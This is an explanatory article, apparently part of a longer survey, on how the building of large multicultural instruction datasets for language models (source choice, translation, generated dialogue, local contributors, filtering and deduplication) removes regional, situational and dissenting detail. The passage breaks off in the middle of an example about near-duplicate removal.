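# Loss of local detail when multicultural instruction data is scaled up

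## What multicultural instruction data is, and what counts as local detail

Multicultural instruction data is training material for large language models. Each example pairs a request that a user might type with a good answer. The requests concern the customs, values, history or everyday life of many societies, and developers use them so that a model can serve people in Hanoi or Lagos as well as it serves people in Chicago. The earliest datasets were built from a few dozen survey questions. Recent ones hold several hundred thousand examples, and some researchers now suspect that the methods used to make them so large also remove the local details that made them worth collecting.

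### From web text to instruction pairs

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict what comes next. After this phase, it can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. The second phase, post-training, teaches it to do so. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the developer gives the model example requests with good answers and adjusts its parameters to make such answers more probable. In preference training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer tunes the model towards the preferred ones. Many developers add reasoning training on worked problems, mainly in mathematics and code.

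Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) generated the instruction pairs in *CultureInstruct* from web documents, one of which describes Vietnamese food. The document opens by dividing the cuisine into northern, central and southern. One pair made from it asks for the characteristic flavours of Vietnamese cuisine, and the answer lists sweet, spicy and sour tastes, fish sauce, mint and basil. Another asks where pho, a noodle soup, originated, and the answer is North Vietnam. Both answers are faithful to the document, but only the pho answer names a region, while the flavour answer gives the model one list for the whole country.

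The difference matters because instruction tuning uses only the text of each request and answer. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the developer adjusts the model to reduce $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. The model may have learned about Vietnam's three regional cuisines in pretraining, but the flavour question does not train it to mention them.

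### Why developers want many cultures in the data

Models serve some societies much better than others. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found almost all reported that models were biased towards Western culture or English, or performed better on them. It also cites studies in which users lost trust in a culturally unaware chatbot and eventually stopped using it.

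Standard post-training does little to close the gap. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million training examples for cultural content. They found it in 65% of the documents they sampled from CulturaX, a multilingual pretraining collection, in 12% of Dolci Instruct, a general instruction set, and in under 1% of OpenThoughts, a reasoning set. The 65% figure probably overstates the share in real pretraining mixtures because, unlike those mixtures, the sample took the same number of documents from every language except English. The decline is also uneven, since the figure for UltraFeedback, a preference-training set, was 18%. Still, developers who want cultural material in post-training data evidently have to add it deliberately.

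Attempts to do so multiplied in 2024. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and GPT-4 helped reword them into a larger training set. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) extracted about 23,000 descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit. *CulturePark* (2024) used language models to write dialogues between characters from different cultures, and *CRAFT* (2024) introduced a method for mining cultural instructions from English web text and tested it on three regions. Pham and colleagues then used the web on a much larger scale, producing 430,000 instructions related to 183 countries, and added several earlier public datasets. The models they trained on the combined data scored higher on cultural benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions about customs, values or local facts.

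### Four senses of "culture"

These datasets differ in what they teach. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 20 benchmarks into four categories according to how their designers understood culture. Sahu and colleagues later applied these categories to training data, with example prompts that make them clearer.

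Culture as *knowledge* means facts a person can recall, such as those about foods, holidays and traditions. A multiple-choice question about public habits in the Netherlands tests this kind of knowledge. Culture as *preference* means the moral, social or political attitudes that a group shares, which researchers usually measure with surveys. In one tagged conversation, a British user regrets the vote for Brexit and asks the model for its opinion.

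Culture as *dynamics* is how people behave in a particular situation and with particular people. For example, a model might be asked whether it was acceptable for someone in Zimbabwe to bring a box of pastries when visiting a friend. A request for a formal email to a boss in Korea also belongs here, because the right tone depends on who is writing to whom. Finally, culture as *bias* covers stereotypes. For example, a narrator takes a Japanese friend and a British friend to a party, and the model is asked which of them was the rude guest. The story doesn't include the answer, so a model that names either friend is relying on a stereotype.

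The boundaries between these categories are unclear. AlKhamissi and colleagues classify NormAd, a test of everyday etiquette in 75 countries, as preference, while Sahu and colleagues gave their tagger a NormAd story as an example of dynamics. When three people sorted a sample of prompts by cultural category, their agreement ranged from 0.24 for French prompts to 0.57 for Korean ones on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

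Even so, the categories help identify what a dataset can lose. A dataset needs to record where a fact applies, roughly how many people hold a preference, and the occasion and relationship for which a piece of etiquette is meant. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, most prominent benchmarks focus on knowledge and preference, which fit easily into short questions with a single correct answer. A developer could cover every country in that format and still teach a model very little about how people there treat one another.

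### The country as a stand-in for culture

None of the 90 papers reviewed by Adilazuarda and colleagues explicitly defines culture. Researchers instead use measurable proxies for it. Of these papers, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Region often means country. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), which draws on what people in nine countries consider important in their own culture, defines its groups by country, citing the custom of the field.

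There are practical reasons for this custom. International surveys sample people by country, and so do many of the available tests. *CulturePark* used language as its boundary partly because its researchers could find no benchmarks for Moroccan or Jordanian culture. A researcher who wants to show that a model serves Indonesia worse than the United States needs only those two labels. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the approach sociologically problematic but practically useful. That seems fair for studies meant to expose a gap, but it is less reassuring when the same labels go into training data and become part of what the model learns.

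Language is also a coarse proxy for culture. In the Arabic web text that Sahu and colleagues tagged, Egypt accounted for 19% of the cultural documents with an identifiable location, Saudi Arabia for 11% and Morocco for 6%. "Arabic culture" in such a corpus is therefore a mix of different countries' cultures, with Egypt's the most represented.

AlKhamissi and colleagues object on anthropological grounds that states are political constructions, shaped by colonial history and migration, and that their borders do not enclose a single way of life. They would keep the nation as one layer of description among several. More recently, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models took on the persona of a given culture, and researchers compared the models' value profiles with those of subgroups within that community. The models were closer to some subgroups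 than to others, and which subgroups were closer varied by community. A generic national persona therefore represents some members of a community better than others. The comparison is relative, though, and cannot show that the closest subgroup is typical of the community or why the model is closer to it.

### Breadth, local detail and the ways of losing it

*Breadth* is the number of countries, languages and topics that a dataset covers. *Local detail* is information that holds for a particular place, community or situation but not for the whole country or the world. Shi and colleagues designed their format to record local detail. Each entry has fields for the group (which may be "Californian" or "international student" as well as "American"), the setting, the relation between the people involved and the share of commenters who agreed. For *CARE* (2025), another dataset, annotators had to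 judge *scope*, the group of people to whom a norm applies, by recording whether a question concerned part of a country, a whole country, several countries or the world.

Anthropologists distinguish thin description, an outsider's report that people of a certain kind do a certain thing, from thick description, which includes those people's own account of why they do it. Short question-and-answer pairs are nearly always thin. A thin statement still counts as local detail if it keeps the limits within which it is true.

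*Provenance* is the record of who produced an example, where, when, in what language and under what terms, and of how it was processed. *Normalisation* means making varied material uniform, for example by averaging answers, keeping the majority view, standardising spelling or attaching one label per country. Nobody can build a large dataset without some normalisation. Shi and colleagues illustrate the need with two phrasings of the same norm, "Japanese do not tip service staff" and "In Japan, people do not give tips". A model gains little from seeing both.

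What can go missing along the way falls into three kinds, which call for different remedies.

One kind of local detail is the source of a claim. Shi and colleagues collected English TikTok comments on posts with hashtags about culture shock and cultural difference, so a remark about tipping in Japan may come from a visitor as easily as from a resident. Once the remark becomes a plain answer in a training pair, that information is missing for both the model and any developer who later uses the dataset.

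A claim can also lose its limits of place and situation. If a sentence omits the region or occasion, it can present a habit of some people at some times as what "the Vietnamese" or "Americans" do. Mwesigwa (2025) addresses this kind of flattening in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, proposing that evaluators start by asking "when is culture?" instead of what culture is. Perfect provenance doesn't prevent this loss, because a pair can link to its source document and still present a regional dish as a national one.

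The loss of variation is harder to spot because it is a property of the whole dataset, and every individual example can still be correct. Shi and colleagues found that some people in South Africa resent having to work out prices and taxes separately, while others do not mind. Suppose that 60 pairs in a training set express the resentment and 40 the indifference, all in reply to the same request. A model that minimises the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over those hundred pairs will, in the ideal case, give the two views probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the developer first discards the minority view as noise, the same procedure drives the probabilities towards 1 and 0. Every remaining pair reports something that people really think, but the dataset no longer shows that they disagree. A developer who has kept identifiers for the source documents can look up a missing author or region later,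 but adding labels will not restore deleted answers.

### An older worry, and the open question

Scholars in the digital humanities, who study cultural material with computers, met this problem before large instruction sets existed. In *Digitising Cultural Complexity*, Edmond and Nugent Folan (2017) argued that cleaning and cataloguing gain the power to "delimit what data are", so whatever does not fit the structure stops counting as data. They draw on Todd Presner's study of an archive of Holocaust testimonies, in which cataloguers assigned keywords to stretches of each recording. Pauses, silences and emotion could fall outside the index, as could passages a cataloguer preferred not to draw attention to, such as racist remarks in one testimony. Anyone who relied on the keywords got a tidier story than the witnesses had told. A visitor to such an archive can still play the whole recording,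 but a model in training never processes what a filter has removed.

Broad coverage is still useful. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, 2025) distinguishes omission, where a culture does not appear at all, from simplification. Wider coverage is the obvious way to reduce omission. If a model has learned almost nothing about a community, even a national generalization is likely to be better than a default American answer. Sahu and colleagues also found that the number of distinct places in a dataset kept rising as they added languages, although the share of cultural content levelled off. The benefit is doubtful when the model has already learned the generalizations about a country. Another thousand pairs that restate them add no local knowledge and may make the model less likely to mention the exceptions.

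Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, a synthesis of more than 50 papers, describes a tension between breadth and grounding. Larger multicultural collections can improve benchmark scores, but they also raise questions about provenance, normalisation and the loss of local detail. The synthesis contains no new experiment measuring this tension, and no one else has measured it fully. *Position* (2026), a call for research on how models change during training, lists as an open problem which cultures are most prone to erasure or distortion, and how the harm varies with model scale, the make-up of the training data and post-training choices. For multicultural instruction data, the problem is to find out which communities gain from a larger dataset and which steps in building it remove local detail.

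## Choosing sources: web text, translation, generated dialogue and local contributors

Dataset builders first choose where their examples will come from. This choice limits how much local detail the dataset can have, because later steps can remove the name of a province or a dissenting view but cannot add one that the source lacked. Most multicultural instruction sets draw on scraped web text, translations of English sets, text generated by language models, or the work of local contributors, and many combine these sources.

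### What existing training sets contain

Developers already hold millions of training examples, so the cheapest plan would be to pick out the cultural ones. The tagging audit by Sahu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many there are. Besides the large general datasets, they tagged two that people from many countries had helped to write. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, a collection of requests and answers from volunteers around the world. The other, PRISM, contains crowdsourced conversations with models for preference training. They also tagged ShareLM, a collection of conversations that users of AI systems chose to share.

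| Set | Use | Origin | Tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pretraining | filtered web text in many languages | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | instruction tuning | older and newer sets, partly model-generated | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | preference training | user prompts with feedback from a model | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | reasoning training | mostly maths problems, many of them model-generated | 0.8% |
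| Aya Dataset | instruction tuning | volunteers | 68% |
| PRISM | preference training | crowdsourced conversations | 50% |
| ShareLM | record of real use | conversations that users donated | 24% |

About a quarter of what users typed in ShareLM, a collection of donated conversations, had some cultural content. That is twice the share in Dolci, a dataset meant to teach models how to answer users. People who donate their conversations may not be typical users.

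Dolci and UltraFeedback differ in their share of cultural examples mostly because Dolci contains more maths, very little of which is cultural. Maths makes up 42% of the tagged examples in Dolci but only 4% in UltraFeedback. Without maths and code, the cultural shares are almost equal, at 21% and 20%. Maths makes up 89% of OpenThoughts.

Subject matter explains only part of the drop in cultural content from web text. If each subject in Dolci had the same cultural share as in CulturaX, about 35% of Dolci would be tagged as cultural, instead of 12%. In the humanities and arts, the cultural share is 88% in CulturaX, 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

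Some of this further drop is probably an artefact of the tagging. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the users' prompts in the post-training data, on the assumption that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer. A long article has many more chances to mention a festival than a one-line request, and a request with no cultural content, such as one for dinner ideas, can still get an answer with a lot of cultural content. However, the researchers also left most of the code out of Dolci before tagging, which makes its cultural share look larger than it is.

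A cultural tag also doesn't guarantee local detail. The tagging instructions count a math problem about the cost of a wedding in India, with prices in rupees, as "general culture", and the model tagged 95% of translation requests as cultural. Such general references, together with factual knowledge, make up most of the cultural material in every set. The annotators had low alpha scores for cultural categories, and the prompts they judged all came from the Aya Dataset, so this check covered neither web documents nor Dolci. With a tag this uncertain, the six-point gap between Dolci and UltraFeedback means little, but the gap between 0.8% and 68% is large enough to be meaningful.

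The annotators agreed more on whether a prompt specified a location, with an alpha between 0.47 and 0.94. This makes the finding that extra languages keep adding places even after the cultural share has levelled off more reliable. But a place counts after a single mention, and mentions are distributed very unevenly. Among the 50 most mentioned places in the cultural part of CulturaX, only one is in Africa and one in South America. In the Spanish documents, Spain accounts for 32% of the cultural material with a known location and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people.

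Further training on only the cultural examples in a translated version of Dolci also helped little, raising a model's etiquette score by just 0.2 points, so developers who want local detail will need new material.

### Native text and translated text

Web text is the obvious source because it is cheap and abundant, and some of it comes from people writing about their own towns for their neighbours. Pham and colleagues could not have covered 183 countries without it. But scraping only collects what people have published, which favours places with many websites and topics that attract writers. Web authors also leave out what their readers already know; local journalists, for example, have no reason to explain who the mayor is.

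Translation can help teach models to follow instructions in more languages. For the Aya Collection, a larger companion to the Aya Dataset, Singh and colleagues used software to translate 19 existing datasets into 101 languages. They also recast 44 datasets as instructions. The two sources together provided 513 million examples, about 2,500 times as many as the volunteers produced, in 114 languages, many of which previously had hardly any instruction data. A model has to learn to follow requests in Sinhala before it can use the language to answer questions about Sri Lanka, and a translated request to summarise a paragraph teaches that skill well.

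A translated question is still about its author's world. Employees of the American company Databricks wrote Dolly, one of the datasets in the project, and it includes a question about why NFL football is called football when the players mainly use their hands. When Singh and colleagues prepared Dolly prompts as a test for all 101 languages, they removed this question and others like it and kept prompts such as "Is art useless?". This filtering was sensible for a test of fluency, but training data filtered the same way would be left with general questions that aren't about any particular country.

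Translation software also makes plain mistakes. One Dolly prompt asks which is a species of fish, "bleak" or "weary", but the Spanish translation offers the words for "discouraged" and "tired", neither of which is a fish. *Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more telling failure, in which an Arabic model that had learned from translated English text suggested having a beer after prayer. That suggestion is culturally inappropriate even if the Arabic is correct.

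*MELLA* (Gao, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared native and translated material directly, but used image captions rather than instructions. The researchers collected pictures from 24 popular websites in eight languages, including Arabic, Czech, Korean and Thai. Some pictures came with alt text, a short description attached by the web author. For others, a model wrote a detailed caption in English and software translated it. The researchers then trained two image-reading models on the native captions alone, the translated captions alone, and both together.

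They tested the models on held-out examples in two ways. For local knowledge, they checked whether the model's description contained the key words of the native caption, such as the name of a public figure. For fluency, they used METEOR, a score for how closely a text matches a reference text. The Czech results for one of the models, InternVL2-8B, make the trade-off clear:

| Training captions | Key words found | METEOR |
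|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 1.8% | 15.6 |
| Native only | 17.7% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 15.6% | 12.2 |

Training on the native captions alone taught the model names but made its prose much worse. Those captions were just labels, while the translated captions were about 18 times as long on average, so the model learned to write labels. Training on both sets kept most of the improvement in naming and most of the prose quality.

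The other results are less consistent. Native captions gave higher key-word scores than translated ones in seven of the eight languages on InternVL2-8B, but in only four on the other model, Qwen2-VL. Most of these scores were below 10%. Volunteers also compared the original InternVL2-8B with a version trained on both kinds of caption. They preferred the trained version 95% of the time in Thai but only 16% of the time in Russian, where they chose the original 69% of the time.

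The design also favours native text more than the headline result suggests. Gao and colleagues told the caption-writing model to describe only what was visible and to avoid guessing at identities or cultural meaning, so the captions had no local names for translation to lose. The native test captions also came from the same collection as the native training captions. The experiment supports the claim that fluent, generic text in a language does not teach a model about the place where people speak it. It does not show how much local detail a careful translation of a good local text would keep. For builders, it still suggests relying on translation for the form of answers and on native material for their content.

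### Dialogue between characters that a model plays

Generated dialogue seems to avoid the costs of scraping and annotation. In *CulturePark*, GPT-3.5 wrote every character's lines. Lily, a character from an English-speaking culture, talked in English with a delegate from one of eight other cultures, such as Abdul, from Arabic culture. Each conversation started from a survey question, such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The prompt contained the answer from the delegate's culture and an instruction to stick to it. Without that instruction, Abdul's opinions conflicted with those of Arabic people.

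The researchers next used GPT-4 to extract the opinions about the delegate's culture. They discarded opinions that strayed from the question or contradicted the survey answer, and thinned out those that were too similar. This process turned about 4,100 survey items into 41,000 training examples.

A survey records only an answer like "strongly agree", but the characters in the generated dialogues gave reasons and brought in related ideas, such as *sabr*, which one extracted opinion explains as resilience and faith in difficult times. The conversational format also seems to help. On tests in Chinese, Korean and Turkish, models trained on the dialogues did better than models trained on plain lists of reasons, even when GPT-4 had written the lists.

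The main tests were content moderation tasks, such as deciding whether a post is hateful, offensive or spam. After training, GPT-3.5's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.45 to 0.69 in Chinese and from 0.37 to 0.51 in Arabic, but only from 0.59 to 0.60 in Portuguese. These gains are useful for moderation but are weak evidence about local detail, because a model can learn to recognise Chinese spam without learning how customs in Sichuan differ from those in Shandong.

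One discouraging example is the extracted opinion "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success." Its speaker, Abdul, is invented, and theSentence generalizes about everyone from Mauritania to Oman. Because the researchers discarded opinions that contradicted the survey answer, the data excludes Arabs who disagree with this view about parents.

Generating more dialogues would not fix this. Apart from the survey answer, everything Abdul says about Arab life comes from what GPT-3.5 had already learned, mostly from the web. Generation can bring out that knowledge and put it in a better format for training, and a stronger model would have more to bring out, but neither can supply a village custom that no training document describes. New material would help most for cultures with little data, but *CulturePark* acknowledges that its models mostly serve cultures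 with plenty of it, because the researchers found too little data on the others for training and testing.

### Local contributors

The Aya Dataset contains questions that nobody translating from English would come across. A Persian-speaking contributor asked how many pigeon nests are in the tower at Meybod, Iran, and gave the answer, four thousand. Telugu volunteers added as many poems as they could find in *sathakam*, a traditional form that children in their region learn at school. A Malay answer about *nasi lemak*, rice cooked in coconut milk, lists the countries where people eat it and adds that in Indonesia it is eaten especially in Riau and Jambi and on the northern and eastern coasts of Sumatra. The Vietnamese flavour list in CultureInstruct has no regional qualification of this kind.

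Not every answer is this careful, and the number of contributors varies widely by language. The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, and its final set has 204,114 examples in 65 languages, but the median language had only 15 contributors. In 12 languages, the five most active contributors wrote every example. Zulu and Sindhi each had a single volunteer who wrote them all. A developer who trains on the Zulu examples is therefore training on one person's interests, spelling and view of what is normal, and can't tell this from the label "Zulu".

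The volunteers were also unrepresentative of their countries. They were 68% men, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. Some made up for this by writing examples with their grandparents.

The number of examples per language depended on volunteers' enthusiasm and free time. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has the most, with 14,597, and Kurdish has the fewest, with 79. Burmese began well with 35 volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Singh and colleagues set no quotas, so they had no way to even out the numbers. Perhaps quotas would have driven some volunteers away.

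Alwajih and colleagues kept tighter control over Palm, an Arabic set. The 44 contributors were all native speakers, and all became co-authors of the paper. They spent about three months on guidelines, which grew to 100 pages, and wrote 17,411 pairs over a year. At least two reviewers examined each pair. Every country with local members had at least two writers, from different regions where possible. The set also includes 4,211 pairs in ten dialects. Dialect matters because the models the team tested replied in standard Arabic about 90% of the time when addressed in dialect.

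The dataset has examples for all 22 Arab countries, but the team found local writers for only 15 of them. Contributors from neighbouring countries wrote the examples for Bahrain, Comoros, Djibouti, Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Somalia, and the team acknowledges that this material may lack the depth a local would bring. Eleven countries, including Algeria and Iraq, two of the most populous in the Arab world, together account for only about 8% of the pairs, or roughly 120 each.

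Questions written by people from a neighbouring country may be easier for models to answer. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, scored 7.3 out of 10 on the questions about Djibouti, close to its 7.5 for Syria, though it seems unlikely to know Djibouti nearly as well. The outsiders who wrote the Djibouti questions may have asked about things that are easy to look up, which would also be in a model's training data. With so few pairs for Djibouti, the score could also be luck, so this is only a suspicion.

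Human-written instructions take time and money to collect. *Aya Dataset* relied on unpaid volunteers for a year. A companion paper, *Aya Model* (2024), describes such instructions as far more expensive to collect than other kinds, and even harder to collect in many languages. Neither paper gives a cost per example.

### Automation for 29 countries, people for nine

Few builders can afford to do everything through local contributors, but most should involve them. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) developed a compromise and documented it unusually well in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*. Their dataset, SCALE, catalogues dishes, garments, festivals, landmarks, historical events, athletes and sports teams. It is meant for testing and steering models and does not contain instruction pairs, but anyone writing such pairs about 29 countries would face the same choices.

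The researchers began with Wikidata, an open, volunteer-maintained database, because extracting items from it costs very little. It has much less on many non-Western countries, and most of that is in English. They then prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro for missing items. In each of ten rounds, the model received the list so far for a country and topic and added 30 new items, producing up to 300 candidates for, say, German clothing.

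A model that runs out of real German garments to list may start inventing them. The team could not pay to check every candidate, so it ranked them by how often they appeared in web searches. It sent only the bottom 30%, where it expected inventions to be concentrated, to three annotators from the country and left the other 70% unchecked. An item was kept if at least one annotator said "yes", a lenient rule that protects regional items most of the country has never heard of.

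After automated collection, the researchers turned to communities in nine countries: Brazil, Germany, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They limited this step to food, clothing and festivals because landmarks and historical events already made up about 90% of what they had collected. Automation had mostly found the things that people write down anyway, and much less about what they eat and wear.

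Local people contributed roughly 200 good items per topic, though the paper does not specify whether this means 200 in each country or 200 across all nine. Even the larger total is small beside the output of the automated steps, but the database lacked these items and ten rounds of prompting had failed to produce them. The researchers report that they paid their contributors and annotators, but not how much. The only sum they give is under $150, for running a test on two finished models.

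Stepanyan and colleagues asked the models vague questions, such as what dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef, and counted how often each country's items came up. Items from the United States appeared in 63% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on average, compared with 3% each for Armenia, Iran, Morocco and Nigeria, and 4% for Ethiopia. The nine countries with community collection included the United States but none of those five. The team had picked the nine to represent different regions and language families, which is a reasonable way to show that a method works in varied settings but a poor way to reach the people whom models serve worst.

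SCALE also relied on country labels, even though it used local contributors. The annotators judged whether an item belonged to their country's culture, so a dish from one valley and a dish that everyone eats both get a "yes". The researchers also assigned one language to each country, such as Hindi for India, English for Nigeria and Zulu for South Africa, which they list as a limitation.

### Spending a fixed budget

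Suppose a dataset builder can pay for 10,000 locally written pairs. Spreading them over the 183 countries in CultureInstruct gives about 55 pairs per country, probably from one writer each. That is less than half of what the thinly covered countries in Palm received. Concentrating them on ten countries gives 1,000 pairs each, enough to hire people of different ages from several regions. The first plan covers far more countries, but only the second could show how people within a country differ.

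The better choice depends on what the model has already learned. If it has learned almost nothing about a country, 55 pairs about ordinary life may help a lot, even if they come from one person in the capital. For Germany or Japan, they would mostly repeat what the model learned in pretraining. So it makes sense to use scraping and generation for landmarks, public holidays and other well-documented facts, and translation for general skills such as summarising. The budget for local contributors can then go to food, dress, manners and family life in places where the automated methods produce almost nothing.

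Within a language or country, the number of contributors probably deserves as much attention as the number of examples. If a dataset has only one Zulu writer, adding a second would show developers where the two disagree, which another thousand examples from the first would not. But recruiting and training a new writer costs more than keeping an experienced one, so projects that measure progress by the number of examples have an incentive to stay with the writers they already have.

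Builders can only guess at present how far to favor local collection over broad, automated collection. None of these projects reports a cost per example, and none trained the same model on two datasets of equal cost, one broad and automated, the other narrow and local, to see which communities gained. Until somebody does, builders will have to weigh the number of countries covered, which is easy to report, against a benefit from local data that they have good reason to expect but cannot yet measure.

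## Turning documents into instructions, and what each filter removes

Very little web text is about customs, and almost none of that text is written as requests and answers. Pham and colleagues had to deal with both problems to build CultureInstruct. They started with Dolma, an open collection of mostly English pretraining text, and processed it in stages.

| Step | What remained | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
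| Starting collection | 2,532 million documents | |
| Keyword filter | 12 million documents | 0.5% |
| Classifier | 214,000 documents | 1.8% |
| Writing of instructions | 1.5 million pairs | about 7 pairs per document |
| Removal of near-duplicates | about 480,000 pairs | 32% |
| Pruning within clusters | about 430,000 pairs | 90% |

The 480,000 figure is an estimate. The researchers give one total for the last two steps, but pruning removed 10% of each cluster, so it must have started with about 480,000 pairs. A final check for overlap with test questions removed another 1%.

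About one document in 12,000 got through both document filters. Pham and colleagues report these counts but did not measure how much local detail any step removed. A few of their published examples show a loss directly. The other losses described here are inferences from the rules they used.

### Customs that nobody calls culture

For the keyword filter, the researchers wrote a list of nine general terms, such as "tradition", "folklore" and "ritual", and a separate list for each of ten topics, such as cuisine and religion. A document needed about three matches to stay, and it was assigned the topic whose list had the most matches. Word matching takes little compute, which makes it practical for searching 2.5 billion documents.

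Many of the terms are scholarly. The list for cultural norms includes "normative practice", "social protocol" and "behavioral expectation". A villager might state a norm by writing on a local forum that you never arrive at a wake empty-handed, but probably won't use any of these terms, while an encyclopedia article about funeral customs will use several. The filter therefore favours text that presents a culture to outsiders. It also favours long documents, because it counts matches without adjusting for length.

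Social life is the smallest topic in the finished dataset, at 4.35%. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding such material on the public web. Their lists of terms may also have contributed, since the one for social life had nine entries and the one for cultural norms had about fifty. Some of the shortage may only reflect labelling, because a page about table manners would match more terms on the cultural norms list and be counted under that topic.

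The keywords also match a lot of irrelevant text. The language list includes "language", "syntax" and "semantic", so a programming manual could pass as a document about culture. This is one reason the pipeline needs a second filter.

A developer can find out what a filter like this removes by comparing removal rates across regions. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with pages on which the owners describe themselves, extracted a country for 6.5 million of them, and ran ten common pretraining filters on the sites. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained local names that the program mistook for foreign text. The same comparison would show whether the keyword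 filter removes, say, Nigerian pages more often than British ones.

Somebody has to read a sample to tell whether the removals were mistakes, because comparing rates doesn't show this. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 web sentences that had gone through four pretraining filters, including the toxicity classifier supplied with Dolma. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not apply to the web as a whole.

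The same audit found that filters differ widely in what they flag. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist of sexual terms flagged 99.3% and Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. A corpus built with the blocklist could have lost much of its text about Central America before anyone searched it for descriptions of local customs.

### A classifier trained on earlier datasets

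The second filter cut 12 million documents to 214,000. Pham and colleagues trained fastText, a small, fast text classifier, on ten existing datasets. They used it to turn each document into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content, and kept the documents whose vectors were closest to examples from those datasets. The ten include a collection of multicultural proverbs, a set of situational norms, and CultureBank, as well as Social IQA and ETHICS, which cover general social and moral reasoning.

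A filter of this kind finds more of what earlier researchers had collected. Lucy and colleagues found a similar effect in quality classifiers, which developers train to select text resembling a chosen reference collection. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia favoured science and entertainment, which Wikipedia covers well. Classifiers favoured news sites when they were trained on pages that Reddit users or Wikipedia editors had linked to.

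The effect on countries is harder to predict. A document about funerals in Malawi could pass because it resembles an example about funerals in Ghana, even if none of the ten datasets mentions Malawi. The classifier may therefore favour familiar kinds of custom more than familiar countries. If so, it would be most likely to remove documents about customs with no counterpart in those datasets.

When the researchers plotted CultureInstruct against other datasets, its examples were missing from most of the area occupied by CultureBank, which describes everyday behaviour. The classifier should have recognised such material, because CultureBank was one of its ten training sets. The shortage probably arose earlier, in the keyword filter or in Dolma itself. The researchers responded sensibly by adding CultureBank to their models' training data.

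One way to test the classifier would be to retrain it without one of the ten datasets and see which documents it no longer selects. Instead of using the classifier, one could select for cultural content directly. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) makes cultural specificity an explicit criterion for choosing pretraining documents, so a document would not need to resemble an earlier cultural dataset.

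### What the generator leaves out or adds

Pham and colleagues wrote the instructions with Bonito, a model that generates a request and an answer from a document and a type of task. At first, its output included made-up details. From the document on Vietnamese food, it generated a question about how long pho takes to cook and the answer "a few minutes", although the document gave no time. The researchers had GPT-4o write 15,400 better examples from 2,200 documents, then trained Bonito further on those examples. They used seven types of task, including summarising, completing a sentence and answering a multiple-choice question.

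General answers suit some of these tasks. A title for a page about three regional cuisines is naturally something like "Vietnamese Cuisine". But detail also disappeared from answers that had room for it. One source document lists places where workers have a legal right to a seat, including the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Kerala and the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The generated answer names five countries "and many others". Most of the human annotators rated it good, but a language model acting as judge rated it only average, partly because the states and provinces were missing.

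The judge was less reliable at catching made-up claims. It rated 87% of the tuned model's instructions excellent, but when five graduate students rated a sample of 234, it agreed with their majority on only 71% of them. One answer it rated good says that Saint Kitts and Nevis contributed significantly to reggae. The source document doesn't mention music, and reggae comes from Jamaica. The generator had filled in something familiar from the wider region for a small country that few documents describe.

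Bonito generates text only in English, and the researchers acknowledge that their dataset may miss nuances tied to particular languages. In one pair labelled Indonesia, the question is whether the *tudong* is a traditional headscarf worn by women in Malaysia and Indonesia, and the answer is "True". *Tudong* is the Malay word. Indonesians usually say *jilbab* or *kerudung*, so a model trained on this pair learns about the garment without learning its usual Indonesian names.

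A developer could detect much of this loss automatically by listing the towns, provinces and ethnic groups named in each document and counting how many appear in any of its seven pairs. Checking for names that appear in the answers but not in the document would help to find invented details.

### When two variants count as one

The largest cut after generation came from removing near-duplicates. Many websites repeat the same information, and Pham and colleagues found many pairs with nearly the same content. They used another model to turn each pair into a vector. For vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

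$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Any two examples that scored above 0.90 counted as duplicates. By the estimate above, this rule removed about a million of the 1.5 million pairs.

Most of those removals were probably harmless. The generator wrote about seven pairs from each document, and a request for its title and another for its main topic can easily produce almost the same example. The risk lies in examples that differ only in a detail that matters. Here are two sentences constructed for illustration, which do not come from the dataset:

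- At Lunar New Year, families in northern Vietnam eat square cakes of sticky rice.
- At Lunar New Year, families in southern Vietnam eat cylindrical cakes of sticky rice.

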